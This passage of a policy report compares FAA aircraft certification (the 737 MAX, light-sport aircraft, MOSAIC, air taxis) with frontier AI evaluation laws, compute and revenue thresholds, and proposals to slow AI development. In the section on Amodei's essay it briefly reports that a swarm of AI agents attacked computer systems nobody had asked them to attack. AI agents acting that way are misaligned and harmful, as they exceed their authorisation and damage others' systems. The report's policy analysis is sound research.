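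The $500 million estimate for a small jet probably includes a lot of engineering that a company would do even if no law required it, such as testing the engines and cabin pressure. FAA officials told AOPA that most manufacturers far exceed the legal minimum. For example, Aviat, a small Wyoming firm, dived one of its planes to 260 knots, while FAA pilots tested it only to its official limit of 191. The cost of compliance alone is therefore lower than any of these estimates, but nobody seems to have measured how much lower.

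The effect on small manufacturers is clearest for light aircraft, because each model sells in small numbers. By January 2023, manufacturers had built 5,321 light-sport aircraft of more than 200 models, an average of at most 27 per model, according to figures in the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023). Spread over 27 aircraft, $150,000 comes to about $5,600 each, or roughly 4 percent of the price, while $25 million comes to about $930,000 each, or six times the price. So a firm that expects to sell a few dozen planes can't enter the conventional market.

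The government's review is a very small part of the cost. AOPA reported that certifying a medium-complexity business jet takes 16,000 hours of FAA staff time over five years. At $150 an hour, that would be $2.4 million, less than half a percent of the $500 million. As with new drugs, waiving fees would do little for an entrant, because the company's own testing and the years without sales cost far more.

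Certification delays can be ruinous for manufacturers. The Hawker 4000 business jet took ten years to certify, while its competitor from Bombardier took four and won much of the market. Beechcraft spent more than $1 billion on the Starship, an early composite aircraft. After a long certification, the plane was a ton overweight, and Beechcraft ended production after building 52. Critics blamed the FAA's caution about composites for part of the extra weight.

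Cirrus's chief executive, Alan Klapmeier, told AOPA that raising money was harder than meeting the rules. He also said that certification is a barrier that prevents "a lemonade stand on every corner", and that a certificate gives a manufacturer instant credibility. Cirrus benefited from both effects, because buyers trusted a company they barely knew, as Leland's model of licensing predicts, and the next start-up had to raise the same millions of dollars.

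### Amending an old certificate

A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate. The FAA then examines the change and its effects on the original design, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove everything again. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft.

A new manufacturer has no existing design to update. Suppose a new jet costs $800 million to develop and an updated version of an existing jet costs $200 million. If each sells 200 aircraft, the new manufacturer has to recover $4 million per plane and the incumbent $1 million. The incumbent can undercut the new manufacturer by up to $3 million per plane even if its jet is no better.

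Small firms can still enter by improving other companies' aircraft. Anyone may apply for a supplemental certificate to modify an existing plane, for example with new seats or an in-flight telephone. The FAA had approved more than 75,000 of these certificates by 2022. Like many biotechnology companies, these firms usually work alongside the large manufacturers instead of competing with them.

### Manufacturers that approve their own work

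The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. In 1992, these employees at Boeing and Douglas outnumbered the FAA's own certification staff for large aircraft, according to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1992). The FAA now delegates this work to approved units inside companies as well as to individuals. Delegation lets a small government staff concentrate on the riskiest questions.

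It also gives established firms an advantage. FAA officials told GAO in 2022 that companies applying to certify an airliner already have this authority, and that it gives them more control over their schedules than applicants have when the FAA manages their projects directly. A start-up without it has to wait for government engineers to become available. Europe's initial requirements are stricter. EASA requires a company to have an approved design organisation before it begins designing an airliner, so an entrant must pay for a complete engineering department years before it has anything to sell.

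When EASA checks delegated work, its engineers evaluate the technical reasoning behind the manufacturer's findings, concentrating on the areas of greatest risk. The FAA checks that the manufacturer's package is complete and reviews high-risk decisions, but it doesn't usually repeat the technical analysis. GAO could not determine whether this difference affects safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how both advantages can make an aircraft less safe. The FAA certified it in 2017 as an amendment to a design from the 1960s. New, larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software reacted to false readings from a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The American authorities grounded the plane for 20 months.

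The amendment gave Boeing a reason to keep the differences from earlier 737s small, because airlines wanted pilots of the older model to switch with little training. Presenting the software as a minor addition served that purpose. A new certificate would have required a fresh look at how the software, the sensor and the pilots' reactions worked together, but reviewers might still have missed the flaw.

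The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, which made the flaw harder for the government to see. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the plane. Congress had changed the law by then, and the FAA has since begun using technical advisory boards more when it assesses new designs.

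One aircraft is not enough evidence that amended certificates are more dangerous in general. After decades of service, most of a design's faults are known, while an entirely new design may have faults nobody has imagined. The danger arises when a company changes something important and the authority still treats the product as familiar.

AI regulators face a similar choice about how strictly to limit the EU's exception for familiar models and developers' testing of their own models. Both save money, especially for companies with earlier models and large testing teams. Stricter limits could improve safety and reduce the incumbents' advantage, but they would also raise total costs.

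### Selling the same aircraft in several countries

An aircraft needs approval in every country where airlines will register it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, manufacturers had to prove many things twice. For example, European authorities interpreted a rule worded the same as the American one as requiring more protection against an exploding engine. Douglas said that several such differences in the certification of its MD-11 airliner cost it $21 million. Spread over the 200 MD-11s eventually built, that is $105,000 each, well under 1 percent of the price of a large airliner.

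American and European regulators duplicated each other's tests. Boeing had to pay for an 11-hour flight test of its 747-400 for the Europeans, although the FAA had already done similar tests. The FAA's head of certification acknowledged that the agency had needlessly repeated many European tests of the Airbus A320. In 1992, GAO found that 87 percent of the significant differences between American and European standards remained after nearly a decade of efforts to remove them.

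Airliner manufacturers could absorb these costs, but even an established company may avoid seeking foreign approval for a small plane. Most of the experts Johnson asked in 2012 thought Cessna had chosen the more expensive primary category for its two-seat Skycatcher mainly to reach European buyers. Otherwise, it might have waited five years or more for Europe to settle its rules for light-sport aircraft.

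A 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU removed much of the repetition. The authority where the manufacturer is based now leads the certification. The other authority validates the result, concentrating on the points that matter most for safety, but keeps the right to set its own standards.

Accepting another authority's certificate saves work, but it can also spread that authority's mistakes. Other authorities had validated the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX, so the FAA's mistake reached airlines around the world. If governments accept one another's AI evaluations, developers will avoid a lot of duplicated work, and small developers will save the most relative to their budgets. But a faulty evaluation would also be accepted everywhere, unless a second authority repeated at least the most important tests.

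### The 2017 rules for small aircraft

American rules for small aircraft once sorted planes by weight and engine type. When manufacturers began to build light planes that were fast and complex, the FAA added stricter standards for them, and simple planes had to meet those standards too. By 2013, many in the industry believed they could limit the business risk of certifying a new plane only by avoiding new ideas. Congress told the FAA to write simpler rules, which took effect in August 2017.

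The new rules describe the result a design must achieve and leave the method to the manufacturer. For example, one general requirement that instrument markings be conspicuous and clear replaced 32 detailed rules. A company can propose its own way of showing compliance, use an FAA-accepted standard written by an industry committee, or follow the old rules.

The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) estimated that the change would cost $3.9 million and bring benefits of $27.8 million. Fewer accidents, because of new requirements on stalling and icing, would account for $17.9 million of the benefits, and cheaper certification for $9.9 million. That $9.9 million saving for the entire industry is less than half of what Johnson thought it cost to certify one aircraft. The FAA evidently did not expect the new standards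 to make it much cheaper for manufacturers to enter the market.

GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found that the FAA had not certified any new designs under the rules by July 2020, although 11 certifications were in progress. Certification takes years, so this means little by itself, but manufacturers and FAA staff both said that reviews could take longer than before.

Much of the delay came from the flexibility the new rules were supposed to provide. One company waited two years for the FAA to approve its method of showing compliance. Another had to produce ten times as much documentation as under the old rules, because nobody had written down which industry standard satisfied which requirement. Some staff checked the old rules to make sure they had not missed anything. The FAA also accepted no new industry standards for more than two years, partly because it had reassigned the person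 in charge of them.

The FAA has since fixed several of these problems. In 2022, it published a guide for its reviewers and a table linking each rule to the relevant standards. But GAO says the FAA has not fully carried out its recommendation to measure how the rewrite affected safety, costs and innovation, and FAA officials say that data on the cost burden would be hard to get. It is therefore unclear whether the new rules brought in more manufacturers.

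The European AI Act's open-ended duty to evaluate may also favor large developers, which can afford to negotiate an acceptable method with the regulator. Small developers may prefer a detailed list of tests, similar to the formal FDA guidance that benefited medical device makers.

### Light-sport aircraft and the accident record

The FAA made a more radical change for recreational planes in 2004. Manufacturers of light-sport aircraft don't need a type certificate. They declare that their design meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, which can audit the company. The category was limited to aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, or 1,430 pounds for those that operate on water.

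Many companies entered the market. Johnson counted 126 new designs in seven years, while few conventional small aircraft were introduced. He attributed the difference mainly to cost, though simple planes are also cheaper to design.

Self-declaration worked less well as a guarantee of compliance. When the FAA assessed 14 manufacturers for a 2010 report, most of the facilities could not fully substantiate that their aircraft met the standards they had declared. The FAA concluded that it needed to be more involved than it had intended and began regular audits. California and New York also rely largely on what AI developers declare about their own practices, and the FAA's experience suggests that such declarations may be unreliable without audits.

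The FAA says that light-sport aircraft have had a lower accident rate than amateur-built aircraft, which their owners assemble and which face no design rules on materials or structural strength. It also says that the fatal accident rate of light-sport aircraft falls between those of amateur-built and conventionally certified aircraft. In a public comment on the FAA's 2023 proposal, Holladay objected that the agency had offered limited data and skewed them to support its case.

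*Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots* (Norris and Skaggs, 2023), an FAA study, was less favourable. It matched 2,585 people who held only a sport licence with 2,585 private pilots. Sport pilots fly light-sport aircraft, need as little as 20 hours of training and don't need a medical certificate.

| | Sport pilots | Private pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who had an accident | 113 (4.4%) | 40 (1.5%) |
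| Fatal accidents | 21 | 11 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 19% | 28% |

Norris and Skaggs found that, after adjusting for age, sport pilots were 1.8 times as likely to have an accident and 2.8 times as likely to have one in which the aircraft was a probable cause. The second figure is more relevant to certification, but its margin of error runs from 1.6 to 5.1. The study had no record of flight hours, so sport pilots may have had more accidents because they flew more. Less training could also explain part of the gap.

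Even if light-sport aircraft are less safe than conventional ones, allowing them could have prevented accidents. Suppose their accident rate is halfway between the rates of conventional and amateur-built planes. The category then improves safety if more than half of its buyers would otherwise have chosen an amateur-built plane rather than a conventional one. The FAA made this argument for expanding the category. Expensive certification can push people towards uncertified products, which for AI might be models from exempt developers or open-weight models that nobody has tested since they were modified.

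The expansion, known as MOSAIC, gave pilots new privileges in October 2025, and its rules for manufacturers took effect on July 24, 2026. It removes the weight limit and allows up to four seats, retractable landing gear and new kinds of engine. An airplane in the category must still be able to slow to 61 knots for landing without stalling, and may not exceed 250 knots. In response to the poor results of its earlier assessment, the FAA also now requires manufacturers to train the employees who judge compliance.

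AOPA expects the new route to take a small fraction of the time and money needed for a conventional certificate. The FAA had no data to estimate savings when it proposed the rule in 2023. It did not accept the first industry standards for the enlarged category until July 16, 2026, according to Aero Corner's *The FAA’s MOSAIC Rules Take Effect*. Accident figures for the new aircraft will therefore take years to accumulate.

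### Electric air taxis

Companies developing electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly forward like a plane, have had to raise money for certification before knowing exactly what it would involve. In 2020, the FAA was still deciding which of its rules to apply to these aircraft. It had issued revised guidance for them by the summer of 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

Joby Aviation, a leading American air taxi developer, spent more than $1 billion on research and development from 2021 to 2024 and ended that period without a type certificate. That sum covers design and prototypes as well as certification, and developers don't usually report these costs separately. Two German competitors ran out of money before certifying their air taxis. Lilium became insolvent in October 2024 after it failed to get a state loan guarantee, and Volocopter followed in December.

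Certification was only one cause of these failures. Both companies were also trying to perfect a new kind of aircraft for a market that did not yet exist. But without approval they could not carry paying passengers in a simpler version while they improved it, whereas AI start-ups routinely sell simpler versions of their products during development. Investors therefore had to fund every month of delay.

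MOSAIC does little to help air-taxi operators. It includes the first light-sport standard for small vertical-takeoff aircraft, but it is meant for personally owned aircraft, and light-sport aircraft can be used for only certain kinds of paid work. Aerospace America reported that Joby's chief executive praised the rule but did not explain how it might affect his company.

### Why so few companies build airliners

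In 1992, five companies worldwide built aircraft with 100 seats or more. By 2018, Airbus and Boeing split the market for single-aisle airliners almost evenly, giving it a concentration index of 0.50. Corporate Jet Investor, which calculated the index, considers the cost of meeting regulations the biggest challenge for anyone who wants to start building aircraft.

Its own figures for business jets suggest that this challenge need not keep new manufacturers out. Between 2012 and 2018, the index fell from 0.23 to 0.17 because Honda, Pilatus and Cirrus began to sell jets. That is equivalent to going from about four equal manufacturers to six. The figures exaggerate the change because they count aircraft, not dollars, and one large Gulfstream costs as much as 36 Cirrus jets. All three newcomers were also established companies. Honda was worth more than all the other business jet makers together,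 and Pilatus and Cirrus already built propeller planes. As with medical devices, strict approval favoured firms that could bring money and experience from another product.

The free-entry formula gives a sense of how large certification costs would have to be to explain the duopoly in airliners. If the market has just enough room for two manufacturers, abolishing certification would make room for a third only if it accounted for at least 44 percent of a manufacturer's fixed costs. Johnson's rough estimate of half for small aircraft is above that threshold, but it includes work that a careful company would do anyway, since airlines would hardly buy an untested airliner and its maker would face huge claims after a crash. The share of costs that exists only because of the law is probably well below 44 percent.

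The history of Bombardier's CSeries also suggests that certification is not the main obstacle. The Canadian company designed an entirely new single-aisle airliner and had it certified in Canada, the United States and Europe by 2016. Two years later, it gave Airbus control of the programme for almost nothing, because the aircraft had cost billions more than planned and was not selling well enough. A trade dispute with Boeing had made matters worse.

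Bombardier lacked scale. Boeing and Airbus each have more than 10,000 aircraft in service, so airlines already have the pilots, mechanics and spare parts for their models. Boeing and Airbus can also spread the cost of a better wing or engine installation over thousands of sales, which forces a rival to spend as much for far fewer sales. These are the escalating sunk costs that Sutton described. They would remain even if governments, which already fund some testing through public wind tunnels, paid for all of it.

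Certification probably protects Boeing and Airbus more by letting them amend the certificates of existing aircraft than by being expensive. When airlines wanted more efficient aircraft in the 2010s, both companies put new engines on existing designs. Bombardier had to develop and certify a whole new aircraft to compete with them.

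## What AI developers have done and argued since evaluation rules arrived

Frontier AI laws are too new to have produced evidence comparable to the accident record for light aircraft. Much of the argument about how they affect competition is therefore about the companies' motives, especially why some of the largest developers keep asking for more regulation.

### What Anthropic's chief executive proposed

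In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access its employees have, so they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

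The first step resembles a rule that raises rivals' fixed costs, because Anthropic already hosts such evaluators and would pay nothing extra. A team of five would cost about $2.3 million a year at the salary The Future Society assumed for red-teaming researchers. With the testing programme priced earlier, the well-funded newcomer's total would be about 2 percent of its development spending. That is a real disadvantage, but it would hardly keep out a company that can raise $300 million.

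A limit on the pace of progress could matter more. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leader stays ahead if every company slows down equally, but if it alone slows to, say, half its usual speed, a rival three months behind can catch up in six months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal. Karpf also noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably.

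In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of the frontier. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

Amodei also describes a way for safety practices to spread without a law. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, some of the safety benefit that supporters expect from regulation would occur without it, although the only evidence he gives is his own experience.

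### The proposed antitrust exemption

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, which could include an agreement to delay new models. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Saunders (2026) wrote in *AIPolitics 29* that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted.

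Republican leaders were unenthusiastic. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies were responsible for making their technology safe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission. He also argued that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

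Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. Their suspicion is understandable. If three companies agreed to release a new model every six months instead of every three, each would save money on training without losing customers to the other two, even if they spent none of the extra time on safety.

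Companies can usually share test methods and incident reports without much antitrust risk, because sharing them doesn't restrict sales. An antitrust exemption matters mainly for agreements about speed, and economic models give different results for those. In Tsoy's model, firms that act together invest less in preventing ordinary accidents than firms that compete, while in the race models a shared limit reduces the risk of catastrophe.

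A government could set the limit itself, and companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to obey it. If Congress preferred to let companies negotiate the limit, it could bar them from discussing prices, have an official supervise the talks and let any developer take part. If some developers were excluded, the others could agree on a standard that only they can meet.

### The dispute over 10^25 operations

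The definition of a frontier company determines whether any of these duties would burden small firms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

A draft bill based on the proposal leaked in October. Sacks responded in a post that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, after Amodei's second essay, he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers that richer laboratories could absorb more easily (EconoTimes, *David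 Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

Sacks would be right about a rule based on compute alone, such as the EU's. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's proposal also includes a company-size test, which would exempt such a start-up. The EconoTimes account of the dispute omits this test. Anthropic says the draft bill puts its proposal into legislative language. If the bill includes both the compute and company-size tests, Sacks's objection is much weaker.

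His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because the dollar amounts are fixed while the industry is growing. A newcomer that spends $300 million this year and doubles its spending annually would pass $1 billion in less than two years. By then, though, the $3.6 million testing programme would cost less than 0.4 percent of its development budget.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, has argued for basing regulatory thresholds on revenue instead of compute. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out that computers get faster, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models. They also object to thresholds based on training cost. If one developer spends $10 million adapting a model that cost another $40 million to train, it is unclear whether the result counts as a $10 million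 model or a $50 million one. They estimate that the final training run for one DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the model cost close to $1 billion.

Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, but the right threshold is hard to choose. Appenzeller and Perault consider the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal too low and suggest that the $100 billion in a Texas proposal would still separate start-ups from large companies. The table applies several thresholds to three invented companies. The first has revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter. The second has $50 million in revenue, spends $1.2 billion on research and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The third has $20 million in revenue, a $50 million research budget and a model trained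 using just over 10^25 operations.

| Threshold | Leading laboratory | Heavily funded newcomer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations alone, as in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, as in the state laws | Covered | Light duties only | Exempt |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| $5 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
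| $100 billion in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A $100 billion revenue threshold would cover Google and Microsoft but exempt a company of Anthropic's current size, even though Anthropic makes some of the most capable models in the world. Revenue is a good measure of a company's ability to pay for tests, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company's model needs them. The states partly addressed this problem by combining revenue with compute. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, also covers a developer that has raised billions but sold almost nothing.

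### Why an incumbent's support proves little

An incumbent will support testing rules if it sincerely fears its technology, and also if it wants to burden its rivals. Suppose the two motives seem equally likely, and that a worried company would support a testing law 80 percent of the time and a company trying to burden its rivals would do so 70 percent of the time. Learning that a company supports the law then raises the probability that its concern is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent.

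A company's support for exempting small rivals is more informative about its motives, because an exemption gives up some of the advantage that a company trying to exclude rivals wants. If a company worried about safety would support an exemption 60 percent of the time, and one trying to exclude rivals would do so 20 percent of the time, support raises the probability of sincere concern from 50 to 75 percent. Willingness to accept rules that bind only the largest firms is informative for the same reason, as is support for duties that would place new burdens on the company itself.

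This test can go wrong in both directions. A developer might sincerely oppose exemptions because a small company's model can be just as dangerous, while another might support exempting thousands of small firms that were never going to compete with it. Exempting companies just behind the frontier would affect competition most, but it would also be the most dangerous exemption.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter makes it unlikely that lobbyists invented the concern, but many of the signatories probably own shares in those companies, so their motives may be mixed. Investors who oppose testing rules also have interests at stake, so although Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz may be right about the burden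 on start-ups, their opposition is no better as evidence than Anthropic's support.

### Lobbying on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was stricter than the later state laws. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so at first it would have bound only the richest developers.

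OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Large developers should have welcomed the bill if they saw testing laws mainly as protection from competitors. Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred and to drop a proposed new agency. After the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then new to the field, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

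SB 53 replaced most of these duties with disclosure requirements and added the $500 million revenue threshold for the main ones. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. Two months earlier, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, the company had suggested exempting developers with less than about $100 million in revenue, unless they spent around $1 billion a year on research or equipment. Its 2026 proposal widened the exemption by raising the revenue limit to $500 million.

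OpenAI preferred common national standards. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a testing agreement with the federal government or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. This would have spared companies repeating similar work for several authorities. However, the five developers that now have federal testing agreements are all large or well funded, and a newcomer could benefit equally only if the federal testing body had enough staff to offer it the same agreement.

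The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Even so, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned in June 2025 that the bill's fines might endanger smaller companies. Leading the Future, a political fund whose early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

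Most incumbents either opposed these three bills or tried to make them cheaper to comply with. Anthropic supported rules that bound the largest developers and backed exemptions for smaller ones, whereas a company trying to exclude small rivals would be expected to do the opposite. But Anthropic gave up little, because the exempted companies were not its closest competitors and it already published a safety framework.

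### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The bill that leaked in October 2026 provides a different kind of evidence about Anthropic's motives, because it would give the government power over the company's own models. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The laboratory could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger.

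Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety.

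Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken the risk threshold from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to stop a model. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Cimino's statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but argued that the government should be able to stop a model first and go to court afterwards. He also objected that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

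These criticisms are almost the reverse of the entrenchment claim. A company that wanted to exclude rivals through regulation would have little reason to make a dangerous model so hard to block. The draft fits better with a company that wants some regulation but also to limit its own costs and avoid 50 different sets of state rules. This motive is still commercial, and it could weaken safety without affecting small competitors.

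### When the federal government delayed models

The clearest case of government control over frontier models in 2026 hurt the leading developers. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

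An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licence requirement, but a company that has seen the government use export controls against a competitor may not feel free to refuse access. For that reason, Lawfare calls the system licensing in practice.

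By a rough calculation, 19 days without the two models could have cost Anthropic about $350 million in sales, roughly 16 times the yearly testing bill estimated earlier for a leading laboratory. This assumes that Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, its third-quarter rate, and that a tenth of that depended on the two models. The real loss was probably smaller, because revenue was still growing toward that rate in June and some customers would have switched to Anthropic's older models.

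Competitors with less capable models faced no such interruption, so in the short run the controls worked against entrenchment. In the long run they could favor established developers, because a newcomer with one product would suffer more from the same delay and have fewer contacts in Washington to ask what the government wanted. Carpenter and colleagues found that familiarity with the regulator helped large drug companies even when the FDA had published its standards. By contrast, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing system in early November, according to The Information.

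The effect on safety is also unclear. The government has not shown what danger it prevented in June, and Mowshowitz, who wants officials to be able to stop models quickly, thought the improvised order had damaged foreign trust in American technology. A formal procedure with published tests and a deadline would reduce the cost of uncertainty for every developer, especially newcomers.

### New entrants and open-weight models

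So far, developers behind the frontier are keeping up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity, one of the main subjects of safety evaluation, at six to seven months. These comparisons leave out stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released.

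Amazon released Ergo only on December 1, so companies are still entering this part of the market. But Amazon is one of the world's largest companies and already sells the computing power that AI developers need. Its entry resembles what happened in medical devices, where established firms expanding from other products outnumbered new firms.

A gap of a few months behind the leaders is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluation costs have kept other developers from reaching the frontier. It is much weaker evidence on whether those costs discourage American start-ups, because Chinese developers with little revenue are exempt from the main duties in the state laws, and any developer can avoid the European duties by staying out of the European market. A model can also be technically close to the leaders and still win few customers.

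### Why nobody can yet isolate the effect of evaluation rules

Chips, capital and talent affect the entry of new developers far more visibly than safety tests do. Since the first frontier laws took effect, Anthropic has spent more on computing in a single quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. US export controls restricted which developers could buy the best chips, and the largest companies competed for a small number of experienced researchers. If fewer new laboratories appear in 2027, any of these could be the reason.

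Frontier AI also lacks an unaffected comparison group like the ones in the drug and device studies. Developers sell the same models in many countries, so the tests a company runs for Europe also cover the models it sells elsewhere. Exempt developers differ from covered ones in size, funding and ambition, all of which affect their chances of success regardless of the rules. The leading companies also ran many of the tests before any law required them, so their costs may not have changed much when the laws took effect.

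There are also too few developers to detect quickly whether the rules have reduced entry. Suppose an average of two new companies reached the frontier each year before the rules, and the rules reduced that to 1.5. Even if researchers knew the earlier rate exactly, they would need about 55 years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rules halved entry, researchers would still need about 11 years of data.

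Researchers could learn more quickly from decisions that companies make many times a year. They could measure how long finished models wait for tests, which models developers keep out of Europe, and how many training runs stop just below a compute threshold. Developers already have most of this information but publish little of it. A law could require them to report training compute and testing costs confidentially to a regulator, which would give researchers much better evidence than the companies' public statements.

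## Shared testing in other industries

Besides exempting small companies, one way to spare them the cost of testing is to let many companies share a laboratory. Makers of aircraft, cars, electrical goods and medical devices have shared laboratories for decades, under arrangements that differ in who pays and who controls access.

| | Who pays | Who owns the equipment | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
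| US government wind tunnels | Taxpayers for construction, companies for their own tests | The government | Companies, the armed forces and government researchers |
| Consumer crash tests | Governments, motoring and consumer groups, and some manufacturers | Test laboratories | The programme chooses the cars, though manufacturers can sponsor tests |
| Product-safety laboratories | Insurers at first, later manufacturers | Private laboratories | Any manufacturer that pays |
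| European medical device certifiers | Manufacturers | Mostly the manufacturers, since certifiers mainly review evidence | Any manufacturer that a certifier accepts |

### What sharing saves

Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million a year to equip and staff, even if it runs no tests. Each test costs another $300,000 and takes two weeks, so the laboratory can do 26 a year. Each user needs one test a year, and requests arrive at random.

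| Users | Share of fixed cost | Own test | Total per user | Average wait for a slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 million | $300,000 | $5.3 million | Less than a day |
| 5 | $2 million | $300,000 | $2.3 million | Less than 2 days |
| 20 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 | 3.3 weeks |

Sharing reduces only the first part of the bill. Even if taxpayers covered the whole $10 million, a firm with a budget of $1 million would still spend 30 percent of it on its own test.

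With n users, the average wait in weeks is n / (26 − n), which grows sharply as the laboratory nears capacity. Five more users would save each of the original twenty users $100,000 but eventually raise the average wait from 3.3 weeks to 25. A company that sells several products can tolerate that delay, but a newcomer with a single product has to pay its staff for almost half a year before it can sell anything.

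Some idle capacity is therefore worth paying for. A second laboratory would cost each of the twenty users another $500,000 and cut the average wait to about four days. The well-funded AI newcomer described earlier spends $300 million a year, so saving 2.7 weeks would reduce its spending before release by about $16 million. A firm with a $1 million annual budget would save only about $52,000, so it would prefer to wait.

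### Wind tunnels built by the government

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958, built wind tunnels that few manufacturers could afford. A wind tunnel blows air past a model or a real aircraft so that engineers can measure the forces on it. In 1928, NACA proposed a tunnel big enough for full-size aircraft, projected to cost almost $1 million, according to NASA's *Model Research* (2024), a history of the committee.

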